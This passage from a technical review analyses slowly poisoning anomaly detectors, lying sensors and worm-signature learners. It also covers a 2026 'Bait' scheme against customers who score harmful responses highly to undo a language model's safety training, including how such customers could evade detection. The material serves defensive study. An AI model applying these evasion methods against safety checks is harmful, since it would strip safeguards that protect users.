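With *N* = 1,000 and *D* = 3, the attacker needs about 19,000 points. The data set has to grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, for each radius, so the first radius takes about 1,700 points, the second 4,700 and the third 12,700. Much of the increase is due to the attacker's own earlier points, which add to the mass that later points have to move.

Barreno and colleagues gave this formula in 2006 as the least an attacker would need. Nelson's dissertation has *D*/*R* in the exponent, which would be correct if *D* were a distance, but he defines *D* as a number of radii. Kloft and Laskov prove the logarithmic limit in another way, and their result leads to the same minimum.

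The attacker can reach this minimum only if the detector recalculates its centre after every point. If it retrains on a schedule, all the attack points in a round sit at the same place. When they make up a share *s* of the data after retraining, the centre moves by *s* × *R*, which is less than one radius. Shifting it by three radii therefore takes at least four rounds, however many points the attacker sends.

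According to Nelson's analysis, the attacker does best by moving the centre equally far in every round. With ten rounds, the new attack points must make up 30% of the data each time, which takes about 430 points in the first round and 10,600 in the last, or 34,400 altogether. The number of points grows by a fixed percentage per round, as in the boiling-frog attack. With only four rounds the total is 255,000, and with 52 weekly rounds it is about 21,000. Adding rounds therefore reduces the total a great deal at first and very little later on.

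The number of attack points needed is also proportional to *N*, so a detector with little data takes few points to move. Barreno and colleagues first analysed a detector with no honest data. The first attack point moves its centre by one radius, and eleven points in total are enough to move it three radii.

### When the detector discards old data

Few operators would want a detector that keeps every data point, because what counts as normal changes. Suppose a new version of a website permanently shifts the average honest request by half a radius, and the new requests still fall inside the ball. A detector with 1,000 old points needs 9,000 new ones to move its centre 90% of the way to the new average, and one with 100,000 old points needs 900,000.

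*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies detectors that keep a fixed number of points, *N*, by removing one whenever they add one. In the simplest version to analyse, the detector removes a point equal to its current average. If *N* is 1,000 and the honest data shift, that average moves 90% of the way to the new one after about 2,300 new points, however long the detector has been running.

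An attacker benefits from the same flexibility. Every attack point now moves the centre by *R*/*N*, the thousandth as much as the first, so the cost is

*i* = *N* × *D*,

or 3,000 points instead of 19,000 for a shift of three radii. Discarding data makes the detector cheaper to move because a new point always has the weight 1/*N*, while in a growing data set its weight keeps falling. A larger *N* raises the attacker's cost, but it slows the response to honest change in the same proportion.

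If the detector removes a point at random, the attacker needs the same number of points on average. Removing the oldest point lets the attacker use fewer, although Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as essentially equivalent and the number still grows in proportion to *N*. The first points removed are honest ones near the original centre, so the centre moves by more than *R*/*N* at a time, and shifting it by three radii takes only about 1,700 points.

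A detector could instead remove the old point nearest to the new one, to keep the collection varied. Each attack point then replaces a close neighbour, so the attacker gains only the short distance between them. The rule works in two dimensions, where 100 points that divide the ball evenly each have a region about a tenth as wide as the ball. In 100 dimensions each region is about 95% as wide as the ball, because volume grows so quickly with width. When Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack, the centre moved steadily at every dimension they tried, and faster at higher ones. At 100 dimensions the rule offered no real advantage over removing an average point.

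The gap between 19,000 and 3,000 points also depends on the target being distant. In the tests on recorded web traffic, the intrusions lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the edge. For *D* = 0.18 and *N* = 1,000, the attacker needs about 197 points if the detector keeps all its data and 180 if it doesn't. Keeping old data therefore gives little protection against an intrusion that already looks almost normal.

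### Honest traffic pulls the centre back

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Barreno and colleagues left honest traffic as an extension of their model, and Kloft and Laskov worked it out. Let the attacker supply a share *v* of the new points, and let the honest ones stay centred on the original centre. Suppose the centre has already moved a distance *x*. An attack point moves it forward by *R*/*N*, and an honest point moves it back by *x*/*N* on average. The two effects balance when

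*v* × *R* = (1 − *v*) × *x*, or *x* = *R* × *v*/(1 − *v*).

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can therefore shift the centre by at most *R*/9 on average, even with unlimited time. When *N* is 1,000, the centre covers 90% of that distance after about 2,600 new points, of which the attacker sends 260. A detector that keeps everything has the same limit, but its centre needs about 11,900 new points to cover the same 90%. As long as honest points keep arriving, the limit depends on the attacker's share of the traffic, while the detector's memory affects how quickly the centre approaches it.

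The limit applies to the centre's average position, and chance can carry the centre a little beyond it. Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance implies that, at a 10% share, the typical deviation is at most about 0.025 radii when *N* is 1,000 and 0.08 radii when *N* is 100. The larger figure is not much less than the shift itself. A detector with a short memory (small *N*) therefore gives a patient attacker more chances for random variation to carry the centre past the limit.

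Solving the formula for *v* shows that an attacker needs a share of *D*/(1 + *D*) to produce a shift of *D*. Kloft and Laskov calculated a required share of 15.2% for one of their web intrusions, and in a simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

| Required shift | Points needed, all data kept (*N* = 1,000) | Points needed, average point replaced (*N* = 1,000) | Share of traffic needed when honest points also arrive |
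|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

The first two columns of figures assume that no honest points arrive during the attack. The shares in the last column assume that the detector keeps learning from every honest point, and Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial.

### Pausing when false alarms rise

As the ball moves, honest points on the far side fall outside it. The detector flags them and leaves them out of the training data, so they no longer pull the centre back. Suppose half of the honest points lie 0.95*R* to the left of the original centre and half lie 0.95*R* to the right, and an attacker with 10% of the traffic pushes to the right. Once the centre has moved by more than 0.05*R*, the detector rejects all the points on the left. The remaining honest points now help move the centre to the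 right, and it settles about 1.17*R* from where it started, more than ten times the limit of *R*/9.

Such an attack causes a flood of false alarms, in this case on half of the honest traffic. Kloft and Laskov propose using them as a signal. If the rate of false alarms exceeds a cap *a*, the operator restores an earlier, safe version of the detector and switches off learning for a while. With this rule, and honest points spread symmetrically around the original centre, the average shift is at most

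*R* × [*v* + *a*(1 − *v*)] / [(1 − *v*)(1 − *a*)].

When *a* is zero, this equals the earlier limit. At a 10% share, a cap of 0.5% raises the limit from 0.111*R* to 0.117*R*, and a cap of 2.5% raises it to 0.140*R*. The rule also makes the shift of three radii impossible at any share. Every honest point lies within *R* of the original centre, so a ball that had moved by more than two radii would reject them all, and the rule would trigger the pause long before that. The figures of 3,000 and 19,000 points therefore apply only to a detector whose false alarms nobody counts, or one that receives no honest traffic during the attack.

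To apply the cap, the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from the new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough for a reliable estimate. Among 10,000 honest inputs, a rate of 0.5% means about 50 false alarms, give or take seven. The operator also has to find out which alarms are false. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a study of monitoring in fraud detection, when the correct labels arrive late, poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone detects it.

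A general-purpose alarm for changes in the data may miss poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested one such alarm, called EDDM, on detectors that learn continuously from the traffic of internet-connected devices. None of EDDM's alarms coincided with a poisoned sample when the attack used false labels, and a few did when the attack added noise, such as one of 24 in one trial.

The formula leaves out a drawback of the pause. In Kloft and Laskov's model, an attacker who triggers the pause has failed, but one who only wants the detector to become outdated could trigger it repeatedly on purpose. Legitimate changes can trigger it too. A new version of a website also produces requests that fall outside the old ball, so the detector stops learning when it most needs to adapt to the new traffic.

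### What the formulas assume

Some of the model's assumptions favour the attacker. It assumes that the attacker always knows where the centre is, which matters more once honest points arrive and move it unpredictably. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption by noting that someone watching the traffic to a server can calculate nearly the same average. They also assume that the attacker can produce an input for any chosen point, although many points correspond to no possible web request and finding the closest real one can take an impractical amount of computing. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* calls this difficulty a strong disadvantage for the attacker. A real attacker would therefore usually need more points than the formulas give.

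The model also assumes that honest traffic never drifts toward the intrusion and that the attacker's share of traffic stays constant. Both assumptions favour the defender. For example, a server might receive 10,000 honest requests by day and 500 at night, with a detector that holds 1,000 points. If an attacker adds 500 requests during the night, they make up half of the night's traffic and move the detector's centre by about 0.39*R* by morning. The same requests are less than 5% of the 24-hour total, and could move the centre only about 0.05*R* if they were spread evenly. Daytime traffic will pull the centre back, so the attacker has to send the intrusion at dawn.

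### Detectors that are not simple averages

Some detectors with more complicated boundaries also rely on a ball, but they first use a kernel to map inputs into a space with many more dimensions. A ball in that space can correspond to an irregular region of the original inputs. Kloft and Laskov's proofs cover these detectors, though the kernel makes suitable attack inputs harder to construct.

Using the median instead of the average changes the size of the shift but not the pattern. For a single measurement with normally distributed honest values, a radius of three standard deviations and an attacker who controls 10% of the traffic, the average shifts by a third of a standard deviation and the median by about 0.14 standard deviations. The median's advantage is smaller than one would expect from the two breakdown points, because the radius already limits how far any single point can move the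 average.

For a spam filter such as SpamBayes, which scores each word separately, the relevant *N* is roughly the number of messages that contain the word, not the size of the whole collection. This is why so few messages were enough to poison the word "agenda". A detector that learns many details separately can be easy to shift in one of them even if its overall behaviour is hard to shift.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies CADE, a tool that looks for programs unlike those a malware classifier was trained on. CADE still measures distance from an average, but a neural network first converts each program into a short list of numbers. Retraining changes the network as well as the average, so a new sample can move all the old points too, and there is no fixed step of *R*/*N*. The ball learns only from inputs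 that look normal, whereas Yang and colleagues assume that CADE's operator retrains on the most unusual samples, after an analyst has labelled them. A sample placed just inside the edge, the best choice against the ball, might therefore never enter CADE's training data.

For such systems, the formulas are at most a guide to what to measure: how far one accepted input can change the detector, how quickly its influence fades, and how much honest data arrives alongside it. Finding the limit itself requires analysing the particular learner. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, developed a method for computing guaranteed limits on the damage from an attacker who watches the training and reacts to it. They studied models that learn continuously from user feedback, where some users may be dishonest.

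## Theory: what an attacker gives up to stay hidden

An attacker who shifts a detector too quickly sets off false alarms, and an operator who counts them can end the attack. To stay hidden, the attacker has to do less harm than they otherwise could. Engineers have calculated how much less for sensor networks in which some sensors send false data.

Each sensor listens for a signal and reports "yes" or "no" to a centre, which combines the reports and decides whether the signal is present. Unlicensed radio devices pool their observations this way because they may use a channel only while its licence holder is silent. *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2015) describes two reasons to lie. False "no" reports lead the other devices to interfere with the licence holder. False "yes" reports keep them off an idle channel, which the attacker can then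 use alone.

### When half the sensors lie

Suppose an honest sensor is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a signal. A lying sensor observes equally well but always reports the opposite of what it observes, and half of the sensors lie. If there is a signal, 90% of the honest sensors and 10% of the liars report "yes", so half of all reports are "yes". If there is no signal, 10% of the honest sensors and 90% of the liars report "yes", which is again half. The centre receives the same mixture in both cases, so it cannot use the reports to tell whether there is a signal.

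*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) calls such a centre blind. It proves that the smallest share of lying sensors that can blind the centre is half, if liars observe as accurately as honest sensors and the centre doesn't know which sensors lie.

Attackers who invert only some of their reports need more liars to blind the centre. If each liar inverts a share *q* of its reports, liars must make up 1/(2*q*) of the sensors. At *q* = 75%, two thirds of the sensors must lie. At *q* = 50%, all of them must, because a report inverted half the time is random, so it adds no information but doesn't cancel an honest report either. Below 50%, no number of liars is enough.

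Liars also need more sensors to blind the centre when their own observations are less accurate. By a formula in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, they need 44% of the sensors in this example if they always know the truth, and 67% if they are right only 70% of the time. Liars can improve their accuracy by comparing observations before they report.

### How much lying a record can hide

A centre can use its records to identify untrustworthy sensors. It seldom finds out whether a signal was present, so it usually counts how often each sensor's reports differ from the group's decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) describes a scheme that excludes sensors with too many mismatches. When fewer than 40% of the sensors were sending deliberately false reports, the scheme could exclude more than 95% of those sensors and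 almost no honest ones.

A liar can reduce its mismatches by lying less often. Its error rate is 10% when it reports truthfully and 90% when it inverts its report, so if it inverts a share *q* of its reports, its overall error rate is 10% + 0.8*q*. Suppose the group's decisions are right, so every mismatch is an error, and the centre suspects any sensor whose errors exceed the honest average by more than two standard deviations. In 100 rounds, an honest sensor makes 10 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so the threshold is 16 errors. A liar that inverts 7.5% of its reports averages 16 errors.

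| Rounds on record | Average errors of an honest sensor | Line for suspicion | Share a liar can invert | Total inverted reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 7.5% | about 8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 119 | 2.4% | about 24 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 0.75% | 75 |

When ten times as many rounds are on record, the share of reports a sensor can falsify while staying hidden falls by a factor of about three, because chance variation grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The total number of false reports still rises, but each round contains fewer of them, so they have little effect on any one decision. If 40 of 100 sensors each invert 7.5% of their reports, together they invert three reports per round, as many as three sensors that inverted every report. With 1,000 rounds on record, the 40 sensors can invert only about one report per round and stay hidden.

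A sensor that lies as often as the limit allows would still cross the line by chance in nearly half of all 100-round records, so a cautious liar has to lie less often. About one honest sensor in fifty also crosses the line. The centre can accuse fewer honest sensors by drawing the line at three standard deviations, but a liar can then invert 11% of its reports.

Longer records help only if the centre knows how often an honest sensor should be wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that buildings and terrain make some honest sensors less accurate than others. If honest error rates range from 5% to 20%, a malicious sensor capable of a 5% error rate can invert a sixth of its reports and still pass for an honest sensor in a bad position, however long the record. Malicious participants in shared training can hide behind the ordinary variation between honest updates in much the same way.

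### Choosing when to lie

So far the liar has picked the reports to invert at random. Its behaviour therefore stays the same from round to round, which makes the liar easier to identify statistically. A liar can instead use its own observation to lie when an honest sensor might easily have made the same mistake.

Suppose a fifth of a sensor's observations are faint, and it gets 40% of these wrong but only 2.5% of the clear ones, or 10% overall. Inverting a faint observation raises the chance of an error from 40% to 60%, while inverting a clear one raises it from 2.5% to 97.5%. A lying sensor could therefore invert every faint observation, a fifth of its reports, and average only 14 errors in 100 rounds. But these lies do little harm, since 40% of them happen to be true. Plausible lies like these give the attacker no advantage against a centre that only counts errors. They are more useful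 when sensors report signal strength, because a small change to a number near the dividing line is enough to turn a "no" into a "yes".

A liar that sees the other reports before sending its own can do much better. If five sensors decide by majority and one is a liar, its report matters only when the four honest sensors split two to two, which happens in about 4.9% of rounds. By lying only then, it raises the group's error rate from 0.9% to 4.7%, exactly as much as if it lied in every round. Its mismatch count doesn't rise, because in those rounds the group's decision always matches the liar's report. Zhang and colleagues include attackers who lie only when they can reverse the decision, but such attackers need to know everyone else's reports before sending their own. Kallas calls that assumption unrealistic in discussing a related attack.

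A liar can also earn trust first. A count of total errors over 1,000 rounds leaves room for 24 lies regardless of when they occur, so the liar can report honestly 976 times and then lie 24 times in a row. A centre that also scores the latest 100 rounds would find about 29 errors instead of the normal 10, but only after the lies had taken effect.

In a "hit-and-run" attack, the attacker estimates how suspicious it looks to the centre. It lies while its suspicion score is low, and when the score gets too high it reports honestly until the score falls. The defence that Kallas describes gives a sensor a point whenever its score crosses a threshold, and permanently ignores sensors that collect too many points. Points don't expire, so an attacker can't erase them by reporting honestly for a while. The defence worked well in simulations with up to three attackers, but it may permanently exclude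 an honest sensor that had a temporary fault.

### Lies that look normal when there is no target

A sensor that always inverts its reports is conspicuous when there is no signal, because it reports "yes" 90% of the time. *False Discovery Rate Based Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantines* (Vempaty, Ray and Varshney, 2012) analyses a less conspicuous attack. The sensors look for a target, and each calculates a *p*-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a reading at least as strong as its own. A small *p*-value suggests that a target is present.

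The system limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of detections that are false. It sorts the *N* sensors' *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with *γ*/*N*, the second with 2*γ*/*N* and so on, where *γ* is the permitted rate. The largest *p*-value that meets its limit and all the smaller ones count as detections. The centre declares a target if there are enough detections.

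The compromised sensors replace each *p*-value *p* with 1 − *p*. When there is no target, honest *p*-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and so are the altered ones. The number of detections therefore follows the same distribution as without the attack, and the false discovery rate stays at its limit. When there is a target, the sensors near it get small *p*-values, but the compromised ones among them report large values instead, and detections disappear.

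In one example with four sensors and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, the chance of at least one detection without a target is 10%, however many sensors falsify their reports. With a target, the chance is 22% if no sensors falsify their reports, 16% if half do and just under 10% if all do. An operator who tests the system when no target is near will find nothing wrong, however long the test, because the false reports change the detection rate only in rounds with a target, which may be rare.

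This concealment makes the attack weaker. Vempaty and colleagues find that the liars can blind the centre only if every sensor is a liar, whereas half are enough when liars invert yes-or-no reports. A liar that sends 1 − *p* mostly just fails to report a target, so it cancels little of what the honest sensors report. Vempaty and colleagues take the higher threshold as a sign that their system is robust, but they did not work out the best attack on it. Liars who cared less about concealment might need fewer sensors.

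The proposed remedy is for the centre to count the detections in the last 30 rounds in which it declared a target, estimate from these how many sensors are lying, and adjust *γ*. This improved detection in a simulation where the share of liars jumped from zero to 70%. However, the 30 rounds can include false alarms, and they leave out every target that the liars hid.

### When the centre and the liars both plan

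The best way to lie depends on how the centre will respond. Kailkhura and colleagues first consider an attacker who doesn't know how the centre combines reports and tries to make individual reports wrong as often as possible. Sometimes the best way to do this is to invert only one kind of report. Suppose a signal is present in 90% of rounds, and sensors detect 80% of signals and raise a false alarm in 10% of the rounds without one. Sensors then wrongly report "no" in 18% of all rounds and correctly report it in 9%. Because a "no" is wrong twice as often as it is right, inverting it would help the centre, so the attacker should invert only "yes".

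If the centre knows the liars' strategy and adjusts the number of "yes" reports it requires, the liars' best attack is to invert every report, provided they make up less than half of the reporters. This result assumes that the centre makes each decision separately, so a liar's earlier reports can't count against it.

Kallas adds a record and treats the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The centre chooses how many mismatches to tolerate before it excludes a sensor, and the liars choose how often to invert their reports. The outcome is the centre's error rate. Kallas simulated 100 sensors, 46 of them liars, with honest sensors right 80% of the time and records of four rounds. When the liars inverted 60% of their reports, the centre was wrong about 0.15% of the time. When they inverted every report, it was wrong about 20% of the time, even with its best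 threshold. A more refined score, based on how probable each sensor's reports were, reduced this to 14%.

In that game the liars did best by always inverting their reports, whatever threshold the centre chose. With only four rounds on record, a test at two standard deviations would let a liar invert two thirds of its reports without being excluded. But liars who kept to that rate would cause wrong decisions less than 1% of the time, giving up nearly all the damage they could do.

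The attacker's best strategy can change when the centre has longer records. Once the centre has identified a sensor that always inverts its reports, it can invert them back, making them as useful as an honest sensor's. An attacker who expects this may do better to invert half of the sensor's reports at random, which leaves the centre no information to recover. Kallas found that this was sometimes the better attack, especially when the centre had long records and good information about the attacker's sensors. Random inversion doesn't hide the sensor, because one that is wrong half the time stands out.

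Sometimes neither the attacker nor the defender has a single best strategy. With 20 sensors, exactly eight of which send false reports, and four recorded rounds, both have to choose at random between strategies, because their opponent could exploit any fixed choice.

### A customer who mixes reward signals

A similar trade-off arises when a company lets customers train a language model on its servers by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each task, the customer's program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A customer can undo the model's safety training by giving harmful responses high scores.

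Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, propose that the company secretly mix harmful responses from another model with the model's own. In the standard set-up, these bait responses make up six of the 24 in a group. If they score at least as well on average as the rest, the company reverses all the group's scores, so that training discourages what the customer tried to reward.

A customer could try to avoid detection by scoring only a share *p* of the responses harmfully and giving the rest random scores. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues call this a "Byzantine" attack. Random scores favour neither kind of response, so the expected score gap between the bait and the other responses shrinks to *p* times its full size. Their theorem gives an upper limit on how often the test misses a harmful group. The limit rises as *p* falls, and halving *p* weakens the guarantee as much as cutting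 the amount of bait to a quarter. But the preference for harmful responses also trains the model to be harmful, so lowering *p* weakens the attack too, until it has no effect at *p* = 0.

The actual miss rate can be well below the theorem's upper limit. In the paper's data, bait responses mostly scored between 6 and 10, and the model's own mostly between 0 and 2. With a gap of 7 on a ten-point scale and six bait responses, the limit is already 46% at *p* = 1, but the measured miss rate against the ordinary attack stayed below 10%. When *p* is below about 69%, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the miss rate. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues expect some intermediate *p* to suit the attacker best, but they ran no experiments to find it.

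The test is applied to each group of responses separately. A company that added up the gaps over a whole training run could detect a smaller *p*, just as the centre with 1,000 rounds on record can detect rarer lies.

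## Experiments on detectors poisoned slowly

The formulas for a patient attacker assume that the attacker can place a data point wherever it does most harm. An attacker cannot do that on a busy computer network, because each measurement adds up the traffic of thousands of users. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested how much harm an attacker could still do to a detector of unusual traffic on Abilene, a backbone network that linked American universities. The attacker's goal was to make the detector overlook a later denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with more traffic than it can handle. Nelson also describes the experiments in his dissertation.

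### How the detector defines normal traffic

Abilene had 12 hubs, where traffic entered and left, and 15 links between them. All the traffic that entered at one hub and left at another (or at the same one) formed a flow, so there were 144 flows. The operator wanted to watch every flow but could measure only the total traffic on each link. This gave 54 measurements every five minutes, counting both directions of each link and the entry and exit at each hub. A flood adds a spike to one flow, and so to every link along its route, where normal variation in traffic can hide it.

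Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had proposed the detector in 2004. It relies on the tendency of traffic on different links to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) treats each five-minute window as a point in a space with 54 dimensions and finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. On Abilene, four directions accounted for most of the variation, and the detector treats movement along these four as normal. For each new window, it calculates the residual, which is the part of the deviation from average traffic that the four directions don't explain, and raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

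Suppose a network has two links, A and B, and their traffic rises and falls by equal amounts over the day. If we plot one against the other, the readings lie near a 45-degree line, which is the first principal component. A flood that adds 10 units to B alone moves the reading 7.1 units away from the line. An attacker then sends extra traffic over B at busy times, so that B rises three units for every unit A rises. After retraining, the line is steeper, and the same flood moves the reading only 3.2 units away from it. A detector with a threshold of 5 units would catch the flood before the poisoning but miss it afterwards.

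The extra traffic, which Nelson calls chaff, works by adding variation. A constant amount of chaff would only raise the average, which PCA subtracts before it computes the principal components. The attacker therefore has to decide when to send chaff, and choosing well requires some knowledge of the traffic.

### What the attacker knows

Nelson compares three attackers:

- An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic. In each five-minute window, chance decides whether this attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff.
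- A locally informed attacker can see the current volume on the link where the chaff enters the network, perhaps through a compromised router. This attacker adds nothing when the volume is below average, and adds more the further it rises above average.
- A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Nelson says that nobody could have these powers, and uses this attacker to find the limits of the method.

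In Nelson's approximate solution, the globally informed attacker puts all the chaff on the links that the flood will use, just as the locally informed attacker does. The attacker does not, as might be expected, poison a large flow that dominates the normal pattern and then send the flood along a different one. Global knowledge improves the timing and amounts of chaff but does not change the best place for it.

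None of the three attackers can remove other people's traffic or falsify the measurements. Huang and colleagues call this an alteration model, in which the attacker can change every data point a little but can't insert new ones. The effort an attack takes therefore depends on the volume of chaff (added traffic), not the number of points changed. Nobody labels the traffic, so the attacker, unlike a spammer, doesn't have to get recipients to label the poison in a useful way.

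The experiment used traffic recorded on the Abilene network in 2004. The researchers added chaff to one week in August, trained the detector on it, and tested the detector on the following week. They poisoned each of the 144 flows in a separate trial and then simulated a flood along that flow in every five-minute window of the test week, about 290,000 floods in all.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. The uninformed attacker gained the least from poisoning. When the locally informed attacker raised the mean traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of the floods. With the same increase, the globally informed attacker caused it to miss 38%, and with an increase of about 30%, more than 90%. Nelson thinks that so much chaff would probably reveal the poisoning.

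The researchers calculated the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at every possible alarm threshold. With 20% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the detector did little better than guessing at any threshold. Lowering the threshold to recover the lost detections would therefore have flagged about as large a share of the harmless windows as of the floods.

The detector also had weak spots when its training data were clean. Floods between Chicago and Los Angeles left small residuals because the traffic between those two hubs already lay close to the normal directions. An attacker targeting one of those flows would not have needed any chaff. Poisoning gives the attacker a similar advantage on a flow of their choice.

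### Raising the poison week by week

A link that suddenly becomes 10% busier may attract attention, so in the boiling-frog version of the attack, the attacker spreads the poisoning over several weeks. Every week the operator discards the windows of the previous week's traffic that the current detector flags, then retrains the detector on the rest. The attacker begins with a little chaff and increases the poisoning every week by a factor of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 or 1.15.

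With a factor of 1.15, the miss rate rose from 3.67% to more than 70% in three weeks. With 1.05 it reached 50% in the same time, and with 1.02 it was above 50% after ten weeks.

The fastest schedule was also the easiest to notice. In its first weeks, the detector rejected a larger share of the chaff than the 5% or so it rejected on the slower schedules. After a month, enough chaff had got through to mistrain the detector, and the rejection rate fell to that of the slower schedules. An operator watching the number of discarded windows would have had to act early, because the later fall would have looked like a return to normal.

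Nelson points out that a one-week attack needs an immediate increase of about 18% in mean traffic to reach a miss rate of 50%, whereas the boiling-frog attack gets there with 5% a week. This comparison understates the traffic the slow attack needs, because Nelson describes the factors in the results as weekly growth in the links' average traffic, and three weeks of 5% growth compound to 16%. The attacker saves little traffic by going slowly, but benefits because no week looks very different from the one before.

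The researchers also ran the slow attack on artificial traffic. Nelson had six months of recordings, but Abilene's traffic changed so much over that period that the detector often performed badly from one week to the next even without poisoning. The researchers therefore generated weeks of traffic from a model with the same daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional harmless surges, but no lasting change. Nelson argues that steady traffic is the ideal case for PCA, so a detector that an attacker can mislead there should also be vulnerable in practice. That is plausible, but the weekly figures may not apply to real networks. Where traffic drifts, ordinary changes could hide the attacker's chaff or undo its effect, and an operator might replace a detector that kept failing before the attack was complete.

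### The Antidote defence

PCA is easy to tilt because it measures variation by the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, which a few extreme values can dominate. The defence, Antidote, instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the readings' distances from their own median. For the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, it is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 1,000, it is still 1, while the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rises from 1.4 to about 396.

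Antidote looks for the directions in which this more robust measure of spread is largest. No efficient formula gives them, so it searches a grid of angles and refines the best candidate. The original detector sets its alarm threshold with a formula that assumes the residuals follow a bell curve, but Nelson found that large residuals were more common than they would be under a bell curve. Antidote instead sets the threshold using a distribution with longer tails, which it again fits with medians.

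At any amount of chaff, the attacker succeeded about half as often against Antidote as against the original detector. Antidote was slightly less accurate on clean traffic, a difference Nelson calls insignificant, but it already performed better than the original with 5% chaff.

Antidote also did better against the boiling-frog attack. With growth factors of 1.01 and 1.02, the miss rate was still below 20% after ten weeks. With the two larger factors, it rose for a few weeks and then fell, because Antidote had not shifted far enough to accept the growing amounts of chaff and rejected more each week. An attacker using these larger factors would have had to launch the flood near the peak in the miss rate, without being able to see when it came.

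The attackers in these experiments had planned for a different detector. The globally informed attack, which Nelson designed to be nearly optimal against PCA, was the least effective of the three against Antidote. Antidote did not reduce the modest effect of the uninformed attack. That attack adds the same amount to roughly half of the windows, which splits the data into two groups, and Nelson notes that any method of this kind has trouble telling the original group from the shifted one. He leaves the worst possible attack on Antidote as an open question. An attacker who knew about the defence might therefore do considerably better than the halved success rate measured here.

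### A simulated attacker in recorded traffic

Recorded traffic includes the irregular behavior of real honest users, which the formulas leave out. The one-week experiment shows that this detector, trained on this traffic with this chaff added, would have missed these floods. It also allows a fair comparison of the two detectors, because both were tested on the same traffic and attackers.

The size of the effect depends partly on the researchers' choices. They used the two weeks on which PCA had missed the fewest floods, so 3.67% is close to the best the detector could do. Every simulated flood had the same volume, although a volume that is enormous for one flow may be ordinary for another. The recorded traffic was not labelled as harmless or malicious, and it may have contained real attacks. To estimate false alarms, Nelson fitted a smooth trend to each flow and counted only the readings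 near that trend as harmless. This excludes the most unusual harmless traffic, which is the most likely to set off an alarm, so the detectors would probably raise more false alarms in use than he estimated.

A recording also can't react to the attacker. On a live network, chaff might slow down other people's connections, or an engineer might investigate an unexplained rise in traffic on a link. The attacker would also need a compromised router or control of enough machines at the right hub. The experiment assumes that none of this stops the attacker, so it measures how much damage such an attacker could do to the detector. Finding out whether anybody has tried this would require records from real networks.

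### Red herrings

An attacker can also gradually mislead a detector that learns exact patterns. Polygraph, a system from the mid-2000s, learned to recognise computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves between machines over a network. A worm can scramble most of its code in each copy, but certain strings of bytes usually have to stay the same for the break-in to work. One of Polygraph's learning methods built a signature from the strings that appeared in every captured copy, then blocked any message that contained all of them.

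Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, showed how a worm's author could exploit this. The author adds unnecessary strings, called red herrings, to every copy. Polygraph can't tell them from the necessary strings and puts them all in the signature. The author then leaves one red herring out of new copies, so they no longer match the signature. When Polygraph captures one of these copies, it removes the missing string from the signature, and the author leaves out another. With 400 red herrings, the signature is useless until Polygraph has captured 400 copies.

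To do this, the worm's author has to find out when a new signature has come into use. A simpler version avoids the problem by giving each copy of the worm a random selection of the red herrings. Suppose each of 400 strings has a 99.5% chance of appearing in any copy. After 200 copies have been captured, about 147 of the strings will have appeared in all of them by chance and will be in the signature. A new copy has only a 48% chance of containing all 147, so the signature misses about half of the new copies. Newsome and colleagues built this version around a real break-in and measured miss rates that agreed with their calculations.

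They also modelled how far a worm would spread in the meantime. The worm attacks random addresses and can infect a million machines, while Polygraph monitors 1,000 addresses. Between one captured copy and the next, the worm infects about a thousandth of the remaining healthy machines. Without red herrings, Polygraph needs five copies, by which time the worm has infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5% (misprinted in one place in the paper as 0.0499%). With 400 red herrings dropped one at a time, it infects 330,000, or 33%. They favoured the defender by assuming that Polygraph never mislabels a captured copy and that every new signature reaches all machines instantly.

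Another of Polygraph's learning methods resists red herrings. It gives each string a score, adds up the scores, and sets its alarm threshold according to how often harmless traffic would exceed it. Red herrings that never occur in harmless traffic raise the worm's total score without changing the threshold. When the worm's author later drops them, the total returns to its normal level, which is still high enough to trigger an alarm. Newsome and colleagues found a different attack on this method that works through false alarms.

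The weakness extends beyond Polygraph. *Limits of Learning-based Signature* derives lower bounds on how quickly any system that extracts patterns in this way can learn a correct signature against an adversary. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* gives defenders a way to estimate the smallest number of harmless-looking samples an attacker would need to get a given attack past three common types of anomaly detector, and checks the estimates on standard test data.

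Recent work on detectors that retrain continually includes two from 2026, the study of CADE by Yang, Lie and Papernot and the *Online AutoML* trials, but neither includes a multi-week measurement comparable to the Abilene study's.

### Poisoned training data for language models

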